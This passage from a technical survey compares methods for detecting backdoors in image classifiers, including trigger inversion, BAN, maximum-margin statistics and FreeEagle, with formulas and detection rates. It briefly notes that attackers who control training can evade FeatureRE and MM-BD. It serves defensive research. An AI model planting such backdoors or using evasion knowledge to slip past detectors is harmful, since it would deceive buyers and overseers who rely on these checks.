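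Some direct evidence supports this. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) plotted the activations of classifiers with six kinds of backdoor, including a warp and image-specific triggers. The neurons most important to the backdoor had similar activations in most pictures with the trigger, but not in clean pictures. Choosing the neurons by their importance to the backdoor favours this result. In *UNICORN*, the same group kept the backdoor-related activations of pictures with a patch trigger and replaced all the others with activations from clean pictures. The network still chose the target class 95% of the time.

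### Stimulating one neuron at a time

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) looks for individual neurons that can switch the network's output. It feeds the network a clean picture, sets one internal neuron to a range of values, and records how each class's score changes. A neuron is suspect if it strongly raises the score of one class, whatever the picture shows. But a clean network may also have such neurons, such as one that responds to wheels and raises the score of "truck". ABS therefore searches for a trigger that works through the suspect neuron, to confirm that the neuron is part of a backdoor.

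Liu and colleagues report detection rates above 90% in most of their tests, using only one picture per class. The detector does worse on triggers that vary from picture to picture. When Wang and colleagues tested it in 2022 with ten pictures per class, it found 18 of 20 CIFAR-10 models with a patch trigger, 13 of 20 with a colour filter, 11 of 20 with a warp and 3 of 20 with image-specific triggers. It flagged none of the 20 clean models. It probably missed the other backdoors because they depend on many neurons together, so no single neuron has much effect.

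### Learning the trigger as a transformation

The detector FeatureRE (Wang et al., 2022) replaces the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse with a second neural network, $F$, that takes a picture and returns an altered one. $F$ can learn a warp, a colour filter or a different pattern for each picture.

If the network $F$ can change a picture without limit, it can turn a frog into a truck, and even a clean classifier will then output "truck". Moving pictures into a class is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if something prevents $F$ from redrawing them as members of that class, so the limits on the search matter as much as the objective.

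Let $h(x)$ be the activations that picture $x$ produces in a chosen internal layer, and let $g_t(a)$ be the probability that the rest of the network gives to class $t$ when it receives activations $a$. FeatureRE looks for a transformation $F$ and a mask $m$, which now covers activations instead of pixels:

$$\min_{F,\,m} \; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} -\log g_t\big((1-m)\odot h(x) + m \odot u\big), \qquad u = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in X}\big(m \odot h(F(x))\big),$$

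$$\text{subject to}\quad \|F(x)-x\| \le \tau_1, \quad \operatorname{std}\big(m \odot h(F(x))\big) \le \tau_2, \quad \|m\| \le \tau_3 .$$

The expression inside $g_t$ is the patch formula applied to activations. It replaces the masked activations of a clean picture with fixed values $u$, the averages of those activations over the transformed pictures. The limit $\tau_1$ keeps each transformed picture close to the original. The limit $\tau_2$ keeps the masked activations similar across the transformed pictures, based on the assumption that different pixel changes have a common internal effect. The limit $\tau_3$ lets the mask cover at most 5% of the activations.

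FeatureRE flags the model if the fixed values move more than 80% of the pictures into one class. It also uses a filter based on symmetric feature differencing to separate injected triggers from patterns that work without an attack. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a Purdue University dissertation, describes this technique as a way to tell the features of an injected trigger from natural ones.

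With ten clean pictures per class, FeatureRE detected all 20 CIFAR-10 models with a patch trigger, 18 of 20 with a colour filter, 18 of 20 with a warp and 19 of 20 with image-specific triggers. K-Arm detected 20, 0, 9 and 2 of these models, respectively. FeatureRE wrongly flagged 1 of 20 clean models and K-Arm flagged none. One false alarm in 20 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 25%. Wang and colleagues also found that an attacker who knows the method and controls the training can reduce FeatureRE's detection accuracy to 65%, though the resulting models lose about seven percentage points of accuracy on clean pictures.

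#### UNICORN

FeatureRE places the fixed pattern in a layer of the suspect network. UNICORN learns a new representation to put it in. One network, $P$, translates the picture into the new representation, and another, $Q$, translates it back:

$$\tilde{x} = Q\big((1-m)\odot P(x) + m \odot u\big).$$

If $P$ and $Q$ leave the picture unchanged, this is the ordinary patch formula. With other choices of $P$ and $Q$, a fixed pattern $u$ can act as a filter or a warp once $Q$ converts the result back to pixels. The search adjusts $P$, $Q$, $m$ and $u$ together until the suspect network assigns the pictures $\tilde{x}$ to class $t$.

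Four limits restrain it:

- Translating a picture with $P$ and back with $Q$ must return nearly the same picture.
- The mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation.
- The altered picture must score above 0.85 on a standard index of visual similarity, which equals 1 for identical pictures.
- A small part of the suspect network's internal activations, by default a tenth, must be enough to produce class $t$ even when the other activations come from a different picture.

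Wang and colleagues tested two of these limits by removing them. Without the similarity limit, the altered pictures became hard to recognize. Without the limit on internal activations, the recovered triggers worked on 65% of new pictures instead of 94%, averaged over eight attacks. A limit can only rule solutions out, so this one probably helps by steering the search away from patterns that work only on the few clean pictures the defender has.

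Across all the attacks and network designs tested, UNICORN's recovered triggers had an average success rate of 95.6%. They often differed from the attacker's trigger but still activated the backdoor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) found that the output of a backdoored network often changes slowly around pictures that carry the trigger. This may help explain UNICORN's results, because a gradient search can then succeed without finding the exact trigger.

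The 95.6% figure, which the TrojAI report cites when it calls UNICORN "a robust solution", comes only from backdoored models. A search with this much freedom might do equally well on clean ones. The detection test is more informative because it included clean models. Wang and colleagues flagged a model if the recovered trigger for any class worked on more than 90% of the pictures. UNICORN detected 19 of 20 models with a patch trigger, all 20 with a colour filter and 18 of 20 with a warp, and it flagged 1 of 20 clean models. It took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

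### A separate change for every picture

The detector of Li and colleagues, CEPA, has no trigger function at all. It gives every picture $x$ its own pixel change $\delta_x$ and requires only that the changes have a similar effect inside the network. For source class $s$ and target class $t$, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s}\Big(-\log p_t(x+\delta_x) + \lambda\,\big\|h(x+\delta_x)-h(x)-\mu\big\|^2\Big)$$

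over all the changes $\delta_x$ and a common shift $\mu$ in the activations. The term with $\lambda$ is large when the changes shift the activations in different directions. For any given set of changes, the best $\mu$ is simply the average shift, so the search alternates between improving the changes and recalculating the average. For a backdoor that works on all classes, the defender pools their pictures and runs one search per target class.

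FeatureRE and UNICORN use a change's success as evidence of a backdoor. CEPA can't, because changes tailored to single pictures usually work on clean networks too. It instead compares classes by how consistent the shifts in activations are across pictures, using the ratio $\sigma/\|\mu\|$, where $\mu$ is the average shift and $\sigma$ measures how far the individual shifts lie from it. Suppose the changes to two pictures shift a pair of activations by (10, 1) and (10, −1). The average shift is (10, 0), $\sigma$ is 1 and the ratio is 0.1. If the shifts are (3, 4) and (3, −4), the average is (3, 0), $\sigma$ is 4 and the ratio is 1.33. The target class of a backdoor should have an unusually small ratio. It should also have an unusually large $\|\mu\|$, because triggers tend to cause very strong activations in backdoored networks.

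Li and colleagues tested CEPA on one CIFAR-10 model for each of four triggers and on one clean model, with ten pictures per class. They calculated an anomaly index for both scores in two layers of the network and counted values above 2 as detections.

| Layer and score | Patch | Warp | Chessboard | Blended picture | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, $\lVert\mu\rVert$ | 27.47 | 7.11 | 7.48 | 7.25 | 0.50 |
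| Layer 5, $\sigma/\lVert\mu\rVert$ | 2.54 | 4.12 | 5.72 | 2.25 | 0.23 |
| Layer 13, $\lVert\mu\rVert$ | 9.13 | 4.10 | 0.23 | 3.91 | 0.75 |
| Layer 13, $\sigma/\lVert\mu\rVert$ | 3.58 | 2.72 | 0.34 | 1.71 | 2.02 |

Both scores reveal all four backdoors in layer 5, but neither reveals the chessboard in layer 13. A defender can't know in advance which layer will work. FeatureRE, for example, was more accurate with the last convolutional layer (95%) than with the ninth (87%). Li and colleagues suggest running CEPA on several layers and flagging the model if any index reaches 2. This rule flags their only clean model, because one of its four indices is 2.02, though they call this case borderline. Each additional layer or score increases the chance that a clean model produces an extreme value, and one clean model is too few to show how often that happens.

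CEPA is also slow. It took about two hours on a ten-class model that had taken 20 minutes to train, and about 40 hours on a 100-class model, even with only two pictures per class.

### Starting from the features that ordinary classification needs

FeatureRE, UNICORN and CEPA test each class in turn as a possible target. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a detector, BTI-DBF, that avoids this. It first finds the activations the network needs to classify clean pictures correctly, then looks for the backdoor in the rest.

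Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, who developed a competing detector, describe the method and its objective. Let $L(m)$ be the average cross-entropy loss on clean pictures, measured against their correct labels, when the network can use only the activations that the mask $m$ lets through. BTI-DBF looks for

$$\min_m \; L(m) - L(1-m),$$

so that the network classifies well with the activations inside the mask and badly with those outside it. BTI-DBF then trains a generator to alter clean pictures so that the activations inside the mask stay nearly the same and those outside change as much as possible. A defender can retrain the model on the altered pictures, or use the recovered trigger to clean pictures before the model classifies them. *REFINE* (2025) argues that such cleaning has intrinsic limitations and proposes a defence that doesn't reconstruct the trigger.

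Xu and colleagues point out that the objective doesn't penalise a large mask and is easiest to lower by letting nearly every activation through. In a model with a patch trigger, the mask let through 8,054 of a possible 8,192. With only the remaining activations, the loss was 2.17, close to the 2.30 of a blind guess among ten classes. The generator may therefore be searching for the backdoor among activations that hold very little information.

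In tests by Xu and colleagues, BTI-DBF detected 5 of 20 models with a patch trigger, none of 20 with blended noise and 7 of 20 with a warp, but 19 of 20 with image-specific triggers and all 20 with colour reduction. Adding a penalty $\lambda_1\|m\|$ raised the first three results to 18, 20 and 18, and the method then detected every model in the other two groups. The penalty needs careful tuning. In one example, the mask let through 7,898 at $\lambda_1 = 0.7$ and 597 at $\lambda_1 = 0.8$. Xu and colleagues use 0.75. A defender can choose the value by watching the size of the mask, without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

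#### BAN

BAN keeps the penalised mask but doesn't search for a trigger. It damages the network slightly and observes where the errors go. It multiplies the weights of each neuron by $1+\delta$ and its bias (a constant that the neuron adds to its input) by $1+\xi$, and chooses $\delta$ and $\xi$ to make the loss on clean pictures as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi \,\le\, \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} -\log p_y\big(x;\,(1+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big).$$

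Here $y$ is the correct class of $x$, $w$ and $b$ are the network's weights and biases, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the damage. In a clean network, the errors spread over many classes. A backdoored network has learned a shortcut to the target class, and the damage tends to activate it, so the network assigns many pictures to that class even though none contains the trigger.

The effect varies between runs, so BAN strengthens it by blocking the activations that ordinary classification needs. It then flags the model if the predictions concentrate in one class. A small backdoored network assigned 3,607 of 5,000 clean images to the target class, compared with 419 for a clean network of the same design.

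BAN needs a clean set about 1% the size of the training set, which is 500 pictures for CIFAR-10. It took 56 seconds on a CIFAR-10 model, compared with 77 for BTI-DBF and 298 for FeatureRE. On a model with 200 ImageNet classes, BAN took 19 minutes and BTI-DBF 97 minutes. Xu and colleagues estimate that FeatureRE would need more than 400 hours for that many classes. Wang and colleagues report a time of only two and a half hours for FeatureRE, using K-Arm's method to choose which classes to search.

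### Do freer searches raise more false alarms?

Xu and colleagues compared six detectors on 360 CIFAR-10 models of three network designs. The table shows their results added together. Fixed triggers, which put the same pattern into every image, are patches and blended noise. Varying triggers are warps, image-specific patterns and colour reduction.

| Detector | Fixed triggers found (of 120) | Varying triggers found (of 180) | Clean models flagged (of 60) |
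|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 115 | 43 | 0 |
| TABOR | 115 | 38 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 94 | 117 | 10 |
| UNICORN | 104 | 139 | 20 |
| BTI-DBF, repaired | 108 | 152 | 9 |
| BAN | 114 | 176 | 0 |

The two pixel searches flagged no clean models but missed most of the varying triggers. The three detectors that learn a transformation found most of these triggers but flagged between 15% and 33% of the clean models. This is what one would expect if giving a search more freedom to change the image also makes it more likely to flag clean models.

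However, the detectors differ in many other ways, so loosening the limits of a single detector is a cleaner test. Wang and colleagues did this in 2022 with FeatureRE, using 20 clean models and 20 backdoored models with image-specific triggers. When they raised $\tau_1$, the allowed change to the picture, from 0.05 to 0.15 and then 0.35, the detector flagged 0, 1 and 3 clean models and found 18, 19 and 20 of the backdoors. Raising the allowed mask size from 3% to 10% increased the false alarms from 0 to 2, and loosening $\tau_2$ increased them from 1 to 2. Each of these differences is too small to be conclusive individually, but false alarms rose in all three tests.

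The right limits also seem to depend on the model under test. Xu and colleagues found that FeatureRE's default limits didn't work even on patch triggers, so they loosened the limits, which probably accounts for some of its ten false alarms. UNICORN flagged every model at its default settings, including the clean ones, and still flagged a third of the clean models after they changed its limits. Wang and colleagues had reported one false alarm in 20. Both groups used CIFAR-10 and shared at least one network design, so a difference this large suggests that buyers can't rely on published limits. Checking those limits requires models known to be clean, which most buyers don't have.

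BAN found 290 of the 300 backdoors and raised no false alarms on the 60 clean models, though with that few clean models its true false positive rate could be as high as about 6%. It doesn't require judging whether a learned transformation is a plausible trigger, which may be why it avoids the false alarms of the other internal methods. But it does need a limit, $\epsilon$, on how much it damages the network, because too much damage would ruin any network. Xu and colleagues, who also trained the models, set $\epsilon$ to 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for the 200 ImageNet classes. An independent test would show whether the same values work on models trained by someone else.

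FeatureRE found fewer of the fixed triggers than Neural Cleanse did (94 against 115), so searching inside the network isn't always an improvement. Xu and colleagues think that a patch affects the internal activations less strongly than a warp does, and that methods designed to find strong effects miss it. They also tested 20 models with image-specific triggers that worked on only one source class. Neural Cleanse, TABOR, FeatureRE and UNICORN found none of them, while BAN and the repaired BTI-DBF found all 20.

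## The maximum margin statistic, which needs no images

All the detectors described so far need clean images, and most also need an assumption about how the trigger changes an image. MM-BD, by Wang and colleagues, needs neither. For each class, it searches for the input that gives that class the largest possible margin over the other classes, whether or not the input resembles a real image. If one class's maximum margin is much larger than any other's, that class is the suspected target.

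With $g_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$, the score of the class is its maximum margin,

$$r_c = \max_{x} \Big[\, g_c(x) - \max_{k \ne c} g_k(x) \Big],$$

where $x$ can be any image at all, meaning any combination of pixel values between 0 and 1. The search starts from an image of random pixels. It repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the margin, keeps them within the permitted range, and stops when a further step makes almost no difference.

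This procedure, gradient ascent, climbs to a peak but can't tell whether a higher one exists elsewhere. MM-BD therefore runs it from 30 random images and keeps the largest margin it finds. A model with $K$ classes gets $K$ scores, and MM-BD flags the model if the order-statistic p-value of the largest is below 0.05. (If every class is a target, none stands out from the rest, and this comparison fails.)

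### Why a trigger should leave a large margin

Wang and colleagues argue that the network over-learns the trigger because it is the same in every poisoned training picture and must outweigh whatever else the picture shows. By contrast, no single pattern identifies an ordinary class such as birds, because species differ and even the same bird looks different from another angle or in another light. They say that over-learning the trigger raises the target class's logit and lowers all the others, and both effects widen the margin.

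An experiment with points in a plane illustrates this. A small network learned to separate three classes of 500 points each, with either 10 or 100 extra poisoned points for class 3. The attack success rate was 92% with 10 poisoned points and 99% with 100, and accuracy on clean points was about 91% in both cases. The largest margin of class 3 stood out both times, but more clearly with 100 poisoned points.

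Wang and colleagues looked for the two effects separately by taking a classifier with a backdoor for "deer" and a clean one, and searching for the input that gave each its highest "deer" logit. The other logits were much lower in the backdoored classifier, although the search did nothing to lower them. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests why the margin is a better score than the logit alone.

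The search maximises the margin directly because maximising a class's logit alone can leave the margin small. In a clean model with 200 classes, raising the logit of "plunger" raised that of "drumstick" almost as much, probably because the two objects look alike. If many classes have such a lookalike, the few that don't will have unusually large margins and may cause false alarms. Maximising the margin instead finds what separates a plunger from a drumstick, so most classes reach a fairly large margin.

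#### The argument for a linear model

Wang and colleagues also give a short derivation for the simplest kind of classifier, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, $g_c(x) = w_c \cdot x$. They assume that the trained model classifies every training image correctly with a margin of at least $\tau$.

Take a picture $x_s$ from the source class $s$. The attacker adds the trigger $v$ and labels the result as the target class $t$. The model has learned this poisoned picture too, so $t$ leads $s$ by at least $\tau$:

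$$w_t \cdot (x_s + v) - w_s \cdot (x_s + v) \ge \tau .$$

On the clean picture, $s$ leads $t$ by at least $\tau$:

$$w_s \cdot x_s - w_t \cdot x_s \ge \tau .$$

Adding the two lines cancels every term that contains $x_s$ and leaves

$$w_t \cdot v - w_s \cdot v \ge 2\tau .$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 3 and the trigger turns stop signs into speed limits. "Speed limit" trails "stop" by at least 3 on the clean sign and leads by at least 3 with the trigger added, so the trigger shifts the difference by at least 6. In a linear model, this shift is the same on any background, including a black one. The trigger by itself therefore gives "speed limit" a lead of at least 6 over "stop", while an ordinary training image is only guaranteed to give its class a lead of 3.

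This does not show that the target class has the largest maximum margin, because the derivation compares only lower bounds. An ordinary class is guaranteed a margin of at least 3 on its training images, but the search covers all possible images, and the derivation does not rule out a margin of 40 on one of them.

The target class's lead of $2\tau$ is also only over the source class, whereas the margin is its lead over every other class. With one source class, a third class might still score higher than the target. If the attacker poisons pictures from all the other classes, the same steps apply to each of them, so the margin is at least $2\tau$.

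The same algebra works without a backdoor. Let $v$ be a picture of a truck minus a picture of a frog. Adding $v$ to the frog gives the truck, which the model already classifies correctly, so "truck" leads "frog" by at least $2\tau$ on $v$. Usually $v$ contains negative pixel values and so isn't a permitted image, but an additive trigger can contain them too. Unlike $v$, a trigger is one small pattern that works on many pictures, but the derivation doesn't use this. The case for MM-BD therefore rests on experiments with networks that are far from linear.

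### Warps, image-specific triggers and correct labels

Wang and colleagues compared MM-BD with six other detectors on additive, patch and blended triggers. They also tested it on attacks that most trigger searches handle badly. It detected 10 of 10 CIFAR-10 models with a warp trigger and 8 of 10 with image-specific triggers, though the latter result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. They argue that the network can over-learn the features that image-specific triggers share in its internal layers.

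Results for clean-label attacks, in which the attacker puts the trigger only into pictures that already belong to the target class and every training label is therefore correct, show how the margin depends on the strength of the backdoor. MM-BD detected 1 of 10 models when the trigger worked on 11% of test pictures, 6 of 10 at 65%, 8 of 10 at 88% and all 10 at 94%. The misses at 11% do little harm because the trigger rarely works. The four misses at 65% are more worrying, because an attacker who can try again needs only one success.

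Training with differential privacy should make detection harder, because it limits what a network can learn from any single picture. Wang and colleagues trained five backdoored models this way. The margins of all classes shrank, but the target class still stood out in all five models. However, the models were only 58% accurate on clean pictures, which is too low for most buyers.

MM-BD is also faster than Neural Cleanse. On one graphics card, it took 27 seconds for a CIFAR-10 model, 37 seconds for a traffic-sign model with 43 classes, 115 seconds for a model with 100 classes and 503 seconds for one with 200. Neural Cleanse took 308, 413, 800 and 11,227 seconds on the same tasks. MM-BD is probably faster partly because it doesn't have to pass a set of clean pictures through the network at every step.

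An attacker who knows how MM-BD works and controls the training can produce a working backdoor that MM-BD misses. The reviewers who accepted the paper listed this as a concern.

### Large margins without a backdoor

MM-BD flagged 3 of 30 clean traffic-sign models but none of 30 clean models with 100 classes. Wang and colleagues suspect that the false alarms came from the uneven numbers of pictures per traffic sign, because a network can become over-confident in a class with too many training pictures.

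MM-BD was tested on a subset of CIFAR-10 with 1,000 pictures in each of nine classes and a larger number of trucks. It tolerated a moderate surplus of trucks but flagged clean models when the surplus was severe. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training pictures per class, so even the severe cases had at most five times as many trucks as pictures in any other class. Many real collections are more uneven. Trainers often compensate by drawing pictures from the rare classes more frequently, but a buyer without the training data can't check whether the trainer did so or how uneven the classes were.

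MM-BD detects a backdoor even when all classes are the same size, so it is not simply detecting the extra pictures that poisoning adds to the target class. Wang and colleagues trained a backdoored model on exactly 4,000 pictures per class, including the poisoned ones, and the p-value was $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$, far below the threshold.

They also trained a model without a backdoor to have a large margin, using clean pictures and an added term in the objective that rewarded a large maximum margin for "truck". The model was 91.4% accurate, about the same as their ordinary clean models, but MM-BD flagged it with a p-value of $1.2 \times 10^{-11}$. That is even smaller than the p-value for the backdoored model trained on balanced classes, so a defender can't treat a tiny p-value as proof of an attack.

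Wang and colleagues reply that no honest trainer would use such an objective. That is probably true, but a trainer can make a network over-confident in one class without meaning to, as happened with the surplus trucks. A class whose pictures all share a feature could have a similar effect, and Wang and colleagues say that ruling out such "intrinsic" backdoors is an open problem. The maximum margin measures how over-confident a network can become in a class, but it can't by itself distinguish a backdoor from other causes of over-confidence.

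### Two other detectors that need no pictures

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, had already proposed a detector called DF-TND that can start from random noise. It searches for strong activations inside the network, without choosing a class in advance. Let $r_i(x)$ be the activation of neuron $i$ in the second-to-last layer. Starting from a noise image $x$, DF-TND uses the patch formula to put a pattern $u$ into it under a mask $m$, and looks for

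$$\max_{m,\,u,\,a} \; \sum_i a_i \, r_i(\tilde{x}) - \lambda \|m\|_1 , \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i a_i = 1 .$$

The search adjusts the weights $a_i$ to select which neurons to stimulate. Because the weights add up to 1, the sum is largest when all the weight is on the most active neuron, so the search tends towards a small pattern that activates one neuron as strongly as possible. The method assumes that in a backdoored network this neuron responds to the trigger.

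The detector repeats the search from many noise images and averages how much each class's logit rises. It flags the model if the average for any class exceeds a fixed threshold. Like MM-BD, it looks for a class that the network favours too strongly, but it measures a rise in the logit instead of a lead over the other classes. Unlike MM-BD, it assumes that the trigger is small.

Wang and colleagues tested DF-TND on 10 backdoored and 10 clean models and reported an AUC of 0.99 when DF-TND started from noise. The patterns it recovered often had the shape of the real trigger in a different colour or position. As with MM-BD, weak backdoors were harder to detect. The AUC fell from 0.99 at an attack success rate of 99% to 0.94 at 82%, 0.91 at 65% and 0.70 at 30%.

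Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested DF-TND on their own models in *FreeEagle* and got much worse results. At a false positive rate of about 5% or less, it found 76% of the patch backdoors in ImageNet models, 23% in traffic-sign models, 5% in models of handwritten digits and none in CIFAR-10 models. The different measure can't explain the gap, because a detector with an AUC of 0.99 must find at least 80% of backdoors at a false positive rate of 5%. Fu and colleagues say that DF-TND doesn't generalise well to small models, and it performed best on the deepest network they tested. They were promoting a competing detector, but the drop from near-perfect results to no detections on the same dataset suggests at least that success depends heavily on the network or its training.

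Fu and colleagues' own detector, FreeEagle, cuts the network in two at an internal layer and uses only the later part. For each class $c$, it searches for activations $a$ that the later part assigns to $c$ with high probability, while penalizing large $a$. It then records how much probability these activations give to the other classes. In a backdoored network, the later layers have learned to prioritize the trigger's features over those of the source classes. Fu and colleagues argue that this gives the target class slightly too much probability even when the activations represent another class. The difference can be as small as 0.01 versus 0.00001.

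FreeEagle averages the stray probability that each class receives and measures how far the largest average lies above the rest,

$$M = \frac{\max(\bar{p}) - Q_3}{Q_3 - Q_1},$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the list of averages and $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are its lower and upper quartiles. If the quartiles are 0.01 and 0.03 and the largest average is 0.23, then $M$ is 10. Classes that resemble each other complicate this. In a clean CIFAR-10 model, "dog" gives some probability to "cat", so "cat" already stands out. A weak backdoor for another class then produces a second high value, which widens the quartiles and makes $M$ smaller instead of larger. FreeEagle therefore treats an unusually low $M$ as suspicious too, and scores a model by the distance between $M$ and a typical value for clean models.

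FreeEagle found 97% to 99% of patch backdoors that worked on all classes, with false positive rates of 3% to 4%, and 71% to 89% of those limited to certain source classes, with false positive rates of 3% to 5%. It needs no images, but it does need reference models. Fu and colleagues used 30% of their clean and backdoored models to set the threshold for each kind of attack and tested FreeEagle on the rest. MM-BD compares the classes of one model with each other, so its threshold requires no other models.

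### Suppressing what a class normally looks like

MM-BD can't use clean images even if the defender has some. Yang and colleagues set out to use such images, because a few can help with two weaknesses of the maximum margin. A class with very distinctive ordinary features may have a large margin without any backdoor, and a weakly learned trigger may add too little to the target class's margin to make it stand out.

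Their method, class subspace orthogonalisation (CSO), is based on the observation that the target class's score comes partly from the trigger and partly from the class's ordinary features, while the other classes' scores come from their ordinary features alone. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeat this observation in *CSO-LLM*, which adapts the method to language models. If the search is prevented from using a class's ordinary features, the other classes should lose most of their scores, and the target class should keep the part that comes from the trigger.

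For example, suppose the score of a class in a linear model is the highest logit that an input of length 1 can reach, which equals the length of the class's weight vector. An ordinary class has a weight of 6 in the direction of its own features. The target class has a weight of 4 in the direction of its own features and 3 in the perpendicular direction of the trigger. The ordinary class scores 6 and the target class scores $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$, so the detector misses the backdoor. If the search may only use inputs perpendicular to the class's own features, the ordinary class scores 0 and the target class scores 3.

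Yang and colleagues prove the general version under the assumption that the weights of an ordinary class are a sum of its own training pictures, each multiplied by a positive factor. They say this holds for the multi-class support vector machine and perceptron, but the usual versions of both also subtract pictures of other classes, which would leave ordinary classes with a score above 0. The proof also requires that no combination of the target's pictures can produce the trigger's direction. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 pictures per class with 3,072 pixel values each, which is normally enough to produce every direction.

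The practical method avoids the second problem by using about ten pictures per class and a penalty in place of a strict rule. It first learns a mask $m_t$ over the activations of the last convolutional layer, to pick out those that matter for classifying pictures of class $t$. The objective is the one that BTI-DBF uses, but with a separate mask for each class. During the search for an input $z$, CSO then computes

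$$C_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_t|} \sum_{x \in D_t} \max\!\big(0,\; \cos\!\big(h(z),\, m_t \odot h(x)\big)\big),$$

where $h$ gives the activations, $D_t$ is the set of clean pictures of class $t$, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Negative similarities count as 0, so the search gains nothing by moving to the opposite of an ordinary truck. For MM-BD, the search now maximises the margin minus $\lambda C_t(z)$, with $\lambda = 400$. The score of the class is still the margin.

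#### What the penalty adds

Yang and colleagues made detection hard by poisoning as few images as they could while keeping the attack success rate near 90%. For each attack they trained ten CIFAR-10 models and ran the detector on each model five times. The table shows the share of runs in which the detector found the backdoor and its target class.

| Trigger | Nine source classes: MM-BD | With CSO | One source class: MM-BD | With CSO |
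|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 82% | 92% | 66% | 96% |
| Chessboard | 100% | 100% | 32% | 78% |
| Warp | 90% | 88% | 0% | 20% |
| Image-specific | 76% | 84% | 10% | 48% |
| Colour reduction | 0% | 36% | 0% | 36% |

MM-BD alone does much worse here than in its original tests, especially with one source class. Wang and colleagues claimed that it works for any number of source classes, and it detected 26 of their 30 single-source chessboard models. But they used 2,000 poisoned images for each model, while Yang and colleagues used about 100. With fewer poisoned images, the network has less opportunity to over-learn the trigger, so the drop fits the original explanation. The claim about source classes holds only if the attacker poisons many images.

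CSO detects many of the missed backdoors and reduces false alarms. MM-BD flagged clean CIFAR-10 models in 14% of runs without CSO and 4% with it. The rate fell from 24% to 14% for traffic signs and from 22% to 12% for a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet. Each percentage comes from 50 runs on only ten models, so it is less precise than it would be with 50 independent runs.

Warps and image-specific triggers with one source class remain hard to find, as does colour reduction. Colour reduction is probably hard to find because its trigger isn't clearly separate from the target class's ordinary features. Yang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between pictures with the trigger and the target's ordinary features in the last convolutional layer. It was 0.63 for colour reduction, close to the 0.73 between two clean pictures of the target class. For a patch, the figures were 0.32 and 0.56.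 When Yang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training pictures instead of 1%, the detection rate for colour reduction with nine source classes rose to 88%. Backdoors that the experimenters had designed to be harder to find remained difficult to detect, and the detection rate fell to 20% in one test.

With the penalty in place, the margin is still a better score than the logit alone. When Yang and colleagues maximised only the logit, the detection rate for image-specific triggers with nine source classes fell from 84% to 66%. The penalty also helps methods that search for a trigger. Added to the pairwise search for additive triggers, it raised the detection rate for patches with nine source classes from 0% to 54%. Added to Neural Cleanse, it raised the rate for single-source image-specific triggers from 28% to 56%, though clean models caused about as many false alarms as before.

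Five pictures per class are nearly as good as ten. With one, the detector flagged clean models in 30% of runs. Mislabelling 30% of the pictures lowered the detection rate for single-source patches only from 96% to 90%, and blurring the pictures made no difference. However, Yang and colleagues took the pictures from the models' own training data, which a buyer wouldn't have. The results also depend on the penalty's weight. At $\lambda = 100$, the detection rate for single-source patches was 70% and the false alarm rate 16%, compared with 96% and 4% at 400.

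## From one score per class to a verdict on the model

A search for triggers or for large margins produces one score for each class or pair of classes, but the defender needs a yes or no for the whole model. Even in a clean model, some class has the smallest trigger or the largest margin, so the defender has to decide how extreme that class must be to count as evidence of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, the pairwise search and MM-BD do this without reference models. They use the model's other classes as examples of unattacked classes and test whether the most extreme class's score is consistent with theirs.

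### The anomaly index

Suppose Neural Cleanse searches a ten-class model and the triggers it finds cover 20, 62, 70, 74, 78, 80, 83, 85, 90 and 96 pixels. The median is 79. The distances from the median are 59, 17, 9, 5, 1, 1, 4, 6, 11 and 17, and the median of these distances, known as the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 7.5. With $s_c$ for the trigger size of class $c$, the anomaly index of the class is

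$$\text{index}_c = \frac{|s_c - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}} .$$

For the 20-pixel trigger, the index is 59 divided by 11.1, or 5.3. Wang and colleagues treat a class as a backdoor target if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. They ignore unusually large triggers because these don't indicate a backdoor.

The constant 1.4826 turns the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, and 1 divided by 0.6745 is 1.4826. An index of 2 therefore means roughly two standard deviations from the median.

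The mean and standard deviation would work less well, because the outlier distorts both. The ten sizes above have a mean of 73.8 and a standard deviation of 21.3, so the 20-pixel trigger is only 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. No value in a list of ten can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is. One outlier hardly changes the median or the MAD. If the smallest trigger covered 1 pixel instead of 20, both would stay the same and the index would rise to 7.0.

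The index can also be high when the smallest trigger is not obviously smaller than the rest. If the 20 were 55, the smallest sizes would be 55, 62, 70 and 74. The median and the MAD would stay the same, and the index of the smallest trigger would be 2.2, still above the cut-off.

Conversely, the test can't flag any class when trigger sizes vary too much. A trigger can't be smaller than zero pixels, so its index can't exceed the median divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. This limit is below the threshold of 2 if the MAD is more than about 34% of the median.

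#### Neural Cleanse's verdicts

In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, the class with the smallest trigger had an index above 3 in all six backdoored models and below 2 in their clean counterparts.

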